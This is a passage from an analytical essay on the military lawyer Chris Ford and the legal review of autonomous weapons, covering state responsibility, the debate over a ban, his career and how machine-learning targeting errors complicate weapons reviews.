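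Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Ford reasoned that it would likewise be responsible for unexpected acts by a weapon it had activated. It would have to stop the violation and make full reparation, unless it had a recognised defence such as self-defence or force majeure.

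State responsibility fills only part of the gap. The state may owe victims reparation, but they have little means of collecting it, and no one is punished. A state is responsible only if it has broken a rule, and as Trumbull points out, the law of armed conflict does not make attackers strictly liable for all harm to civilians. If the decision in January was reasonable and the people in charge kept taking proper care, the airliner's destruction might not be a violation. Ford admitted that even when there is a violation, jurisdictional problems would hinder claims in the International Court of Justice and in national courts. Human Rights Watch added that the American government is presumptively immune from civil suits, as are contractors who build a weapon to its specifications. It also argued that compensation cannot replace a finding that someone was to blame.

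JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) makes the same complaint, arguing that the rules on responsibility have not caught up with weapons already in the field. One of its examples is Bullfrog, which automatically aims firearms at drones and was selected by the US Marine Corps in July 2026. Like Phalanx, which Ford thought the law could handle, Bullfrog defends against machines, so the January weapon is a much better test of his argument.

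### Who should set the limits

The arguments of Trumbull, Human Rights Watch and the Army lawyer Bryan Jack, who defends the existing law, bear directly on Ford's, though none of them was answering him. Neither Trumbull nor Jack mentions Ford in his post, and Human Rights Watch published its report before Ford's article came out.

Jack (2025), in *The Law and LAWS*, reaches much the same conclusion as Ford but is less hopeful about the technology. At a symposium in May 2025, none of the technical experts would say how accurate these weapons should be, even ten to fifteen years ahead. Jack concludes that the weapons will be imperfect but that existing law can still govern them. As evidence, he lists systems from recent wars, including the Harpy and Russia's Lancet-3, and says states have generally used such weapons without breaking the law. He offers little proof of this claim, which outsiders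 would find hard to check.

His comparison with landmines can also support either side of the argument. Jack stresses that landmines have never been banned outright. But governments wrote special rules for them, and many joined a treaty against anti-personnel mines, because they did not think the general law was enough.

The two sides differ less in practice than the argument over a ban suggests. As Jack describes its position, the ICRC wants binding rules that would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, limit the number of attacks and keep the weapons out of densely populated areas. Ford's restriction uses very similar limits on targets, time and place, but he would leave commanders to choose them case by case. Jack likewise wants commanders to have the option of switching on a limit to military objects.

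Human Rights Watch distrusted that choice because of the history of cluster munitions. Defenders of these weapons used to argue that armies could lawfully drop them on an isolated target in the desert, but armies used them widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Ford could answer that existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But his desert example is open to the same objection, because an army that buys a weapon for the desert can also use it in a city, and under his scheme the main safeguard is the judgement of the commander who wants to use it.

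## Senior legal posts after Newport and the legal review of new weapons

Ford left Newport for the Pentagon, where he became deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer. The chairman advises the president but does not command forces in battle, and the chairman's lawyers work largely on plans, orders and rules that apply to all the services. An author note on the website of the bookseller Abbey's lists Ford in this job around the time his book came out in December 2018.

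His next two posts have no published dates, but a biography in the U.S. Naval War College's *Program of Events* gives their order. He was first deputy staff judge advocate of XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. He then became staff judge advocate of the 1st Special Forces Command (Airborne), which contains the Army's Special Forces, civil affairs and psychological operations units, including his earlier unit, the 1st Special Forces Group. By December 2022 he was a colonel and staff judge advocate of Army Futures Command, so he held both posts within about four years.

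The undated short biography *Chris Ford* also lists Army Futures Command as his current post. The public record of his career includes no later military post and no academic post after Newport.

### *Complex Battlespaces*

Ford edited one book in these years, *Complex Battlespaces* (Williams and Ford, 2018), with Winston Williams, a law professor at West Point. Its fourteen chapters on the law of armed conflict were meant to give "both academic and practitioner perspectives". The book grew out of a conference and was the first in a series from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war. Michael Schmitt, Ford's co-author on Syria, was the series' general editor. Oxford University Press published the book on 21 December 2018, but some catalogues use the imprint year and list it as Ford and Williams (2019).

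The editors arranged the chapters around four sources of complexity in modern war: overlapping bodies of law, governance, technology and fighting in cities. Ford's own chapter, "Personal Self-Defense and the Standing Rules of Engagement", belongs to the first group. The standing rules are the chairman's general instructions on when the American military may use force, including outside a war, so the subject was close to Ford's work at the Pentagon.

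Michael Meier, rather than Ford, wrote the chapter on autonomous weapons. Meier had delivered the American opening statement in Geneva in 2016. Another chapter, by the law professor Laurie Blank, deals with certainty and reasonableness in the use of new technologies. Ford had left a similar question open in his 2017 article.

### Army Futures Command and its lawyers

The Army created Army Futures Command in 2018 to prepare for future wars, with headquarters in Austin, Texas. Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025) that it had more than 17,000 staff. Its work included forecasting future battlefield conditions, doing research, running experiments and writing requirements for new systems. Ford was therefore advising people at the start of a weapon's development, years before any commander could use it.

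Much of the legal work had little to do with war. Thompson (2022), in *Army lawyer's legal expertise enables acquisition wins at Futures Command*, profiled Ronald Sullivan, the civilian who ran the legal office's branch for acquisition, personnel and ethics and also guided lawyers who worked on intellectual property. One of the branch's biggest projects was finding a legal basis for the Army Software Factory, where soldiers develop software. Sullivan thought there had been about ten ways to do it. He said a lawyer in such a command should not have "a binary yes/no mentality". This is good advice on contracts, where a lawyer can often find another way to achieve the same goal, but a weapons review sometimes has to conclude that a weapon is unlawful.

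Ford kept up his interest in the law of armed conflict, and on 14 December 2022 he returned to Newport for the Naval War College's conference, where he sat on a panel called "Emerging and Evolving Weapons". The college listed the panel's subjects as thermobaric, hypersonic and loitering weapons and the military use of civilian objects. The other panellists were Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Heather Harrison Dinniss of the Swedish Defence University, and Meier, who by then was reviewing proposed weapons for the Army's top lawyer. Ford's remarks are not public because the conference took place under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what.

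The Army merged Army Futures Command with Training and Doctrine Command, which ran the Army's schools and wrote its manuals, according to the Signal Corps journal *Army Communicator*. The merged Transformation and Training Command was founded on 2 October 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *United States Army Transformation and Training Command*. A subordinate Futures and Concepts Command followed on 12 February 2026, according to the U.S. Army. A job notice on the federal recruitment site USAJOBS shows that the merged command has its own staff judge advocate's office, but no public source shows whether Ford moved to it.

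### What a weapons review examines

A weapons review is a legal examination of a new weapon before anyone uses it in war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but it reviewed weapons before the treaty existed, and its own rules still require such reviews.

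The Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain the American review procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Reviewers ask whether the designers meant the weapon to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they look at how the armed forces plan to use it and may recommend restrictions, training or rules of engagement.

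Ford argued in 2017 that autonomy alone would rarely make a weapon fail the first two tests. He is plainly right about suffering, since a bullet causes the same wound whether a person or a computer fires it. His claim is less certain for indiscriminate weapons, which include those that a user cannot aim or whose effects nobody can control. At the top level of Ford's scale, a machine selects its targets unpredictably and does not report to anyone. It is hard to see how a reviewer could approve such a weapon for use near civilians.

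Ford expected more difficulty with the next stage, when reviewers consider the weapon's normal and expected use. They need evidence of how it will behave, and that evidence can easily be misleading if the weapon relies on machine learning.

### Bad data, woods and weather

Ford explained the problem using supervised learning, the most common method of training such software. Engineers give a program many labelled examples, perhaps millions of pictures of tanks, and it adjusts itself until it can identify tanks in new pictures.

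His first worry was bad training data. If someone labels pictures of trucks as tanks, the program will become worse at recognising both. His second was training data that does not match the battlefield. If every tank in the pictures is in a wood, the program may learn to identify tanks partly by the trees and fail to find them in a desert. Ford stressed that the software is not malfunctioning in either case. It has learned the patterns in its training data, so checking the code for faults would find nothing wrong.

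These two mistakes have different legal consequences. A weapon that misses tanks in the desert lets the enemy escape but does not break the law, while one that has learned to classify trucks as tanks may attack civilian traffic. The training in the woods could also cause this more dangerous error if the program relies so heavily on the trees that it mistakes a logging vehicle for a tank. Ford's example covers only the missed tanks. A reviewer would have to test for both errors, which means testing the weapon on many objects it should not attack.

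Ford used the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone, to show how little a single test result may prove. In his hypothetical, the drone can tell military targets from civilian objects 98 per cent of the time in dry, sunny weather. That figure is useful to a commander in those conditions, but it does not show how the drone performs at night or in rain or fog. A bullet, by contrast, works the same way in daylight and in darkness.

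The Harpy is an odd choice for this example because it homes in on radio emissions, which sunshine hardly affects. A drone that finds its targets with a camera would have been a better example. The principle is still sound, but it makes testing very expensive. Four kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, and day and night give 32 combinations. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon is right at least 98 per cent of the time, testers need about 150 trials in a row without an error. Doing this for every combination would take nearly 4,800 trials, without including any in which the enemy tries to hide something.

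### Three reviews instead of two

Ford's practical answer was that the review should state the circumstances for which it approves the weapon. Testers then need to cover only those circumstances, and if fog is not among them, a commander knows that nobody has approved the weapon for use in fog. Ford is again relying on restrictions, but here the reviewer sets the first limits. This partly meets the objection that his scheme leaves too much to the commander who wants to use the weapon.

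He also wanted the review to state which tasks belong to the machine and which to people. He thought engineers and other specialists should take part, or else the lawyers should know enough to understand the test results themselves.

He wrote that a weapon should ideally be reviewed first when someone proposes moving it from research into development, and again before it reaches the troops. After that, lawyers should review it periodically, using reports on how it is working. Developers, reviewers and users would need a regular way to share this information.

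The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already required the first two reviews, as Ford acknowledged in a footnote. His addition was the periodic review. He did not say how often it should happen or who could withdraw a weapon that failed. He asked whether all copies of a weapon have had the same training and whether the weapon keeps learning in the field. If it does, the weapon in use may soon differ from the one that lawyers approved, and two drones that were identical when built may come to behave differently.

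### The rules now

Directive 3000.09 is still the main American policy on autonomous weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explained that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon is exempt. These reviews are in addition to the ordinary legal review.

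Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the senior review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

Army Regulation 27-53 governs the Army's legal reviews of weapons. The National Security Law Division, part of the office of the Judge Advocate General in Washington, normally writes them, although the Judge Advocate General can assign reviews of particular systems to other offices. The legal office at Army Futures Command therefore did not usually write final reviews, even though the command worked on weapons at the stage when Ford wanted the first review.

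The Army's rules and Ford's proposal require a new review under different conditions. According to McKee and Colclough, the original legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. Ford's third review would apply even if no one had changed the weapon. This matters for weapons that use machine learning, which can become unreliable when the battlefield changes, even if their software stays the same.

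A new version of the directive is overdue. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until early September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared, and there was no sign of a published text by early December. The annual review may resemble Ford's proposal, but it covers the policy, not individual weapons.

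The update could also widen the range of systems that need approval. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the directive to cover both drones and the software that chooses targets and assigns drones to attack them. This is consistent with Ford's view of autonomy as a capability built from several technologies. If one program directs a thousand drones, a reviewer who examines only a drone will miss the software that chooses the targets.

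### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025 Army Futures Command's legal office co-hosted the third annual Future of Warfare and the Law Symposium with the Lieber Institute and the University of Texas's Strauss Center. Lawyers and technical experts considered what war might look like in 2040, beginning with a forecast of future threats from the command's intelligence staff. For the first time, the Army formally recognised the symposium as one of its warfighting experiments. Colclough does not mention Ford in her introduction to the posts that followed, which include those by Charles Trumbull and Bryan Jack.

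One scenario closely matched Ford's worry about training data that does not fit the battlefield. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the other side's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as targets, and engineers respond with a software update. McKee and Colclough wrote that an army may need to make such changes within hours, because the enemy will soon try another disguise. They asked when such an update requires a new legal review.

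The existing rules differ on whether the updated weapon needs a new legal review. On a plain reading, the Army's test might not require one, because the weapon is still intended to destroy tanks and has the same warhead. Yet the update changes which objects the weapon will attack, which matters most for civilians. A program that has just learned to associate tyres with tanks might fire at a lorry carrying tyres to a garage. Defense Department Directive 2311.01 requires legal review of all new or modified weapons, and McKee and Colclough mention no exception in it for small changes.

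They think that the Army's central system cannot keep pace with this kind of fighting, and they propose three reforms. Lawyers in the field could write preliminary reviews and send them up for final approval. Headquarters in a theatre of war could take over some categories of review, perhaps those of modifications to a system that Washington has already approved. The National Security Law Division could also set up a faster board that uses AI to help sort cases by urgency.

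Reviews in the field would be quick, but they are hard to reconcile with Ford's advice that reviewers should understand the technology. A brigade has very few lawyers, as Ford knew from Baghdad, and they are unlikely to know how to check a set of training images. They also advise the commander who is waiting for the weapon. Ford's periodic review could be too slow. Reports from users would show that the weapon was missing tanks, but a scheduled review might come months after the enemy had switched from tyres to something else.

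Approving a basic system and checking modifications locally looks like the most promising of these options. In the first review, reviewers could state which changes it covers, such as new pictures of a tank that the weapon is approved to attack, and require a standard test against civilian vehicles before each update goes out. Someone would still have to decide which changes are too large for a local check. McKee and Colclough want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, but they don't say when retraining a weapon against new enemy tactics should count as one.
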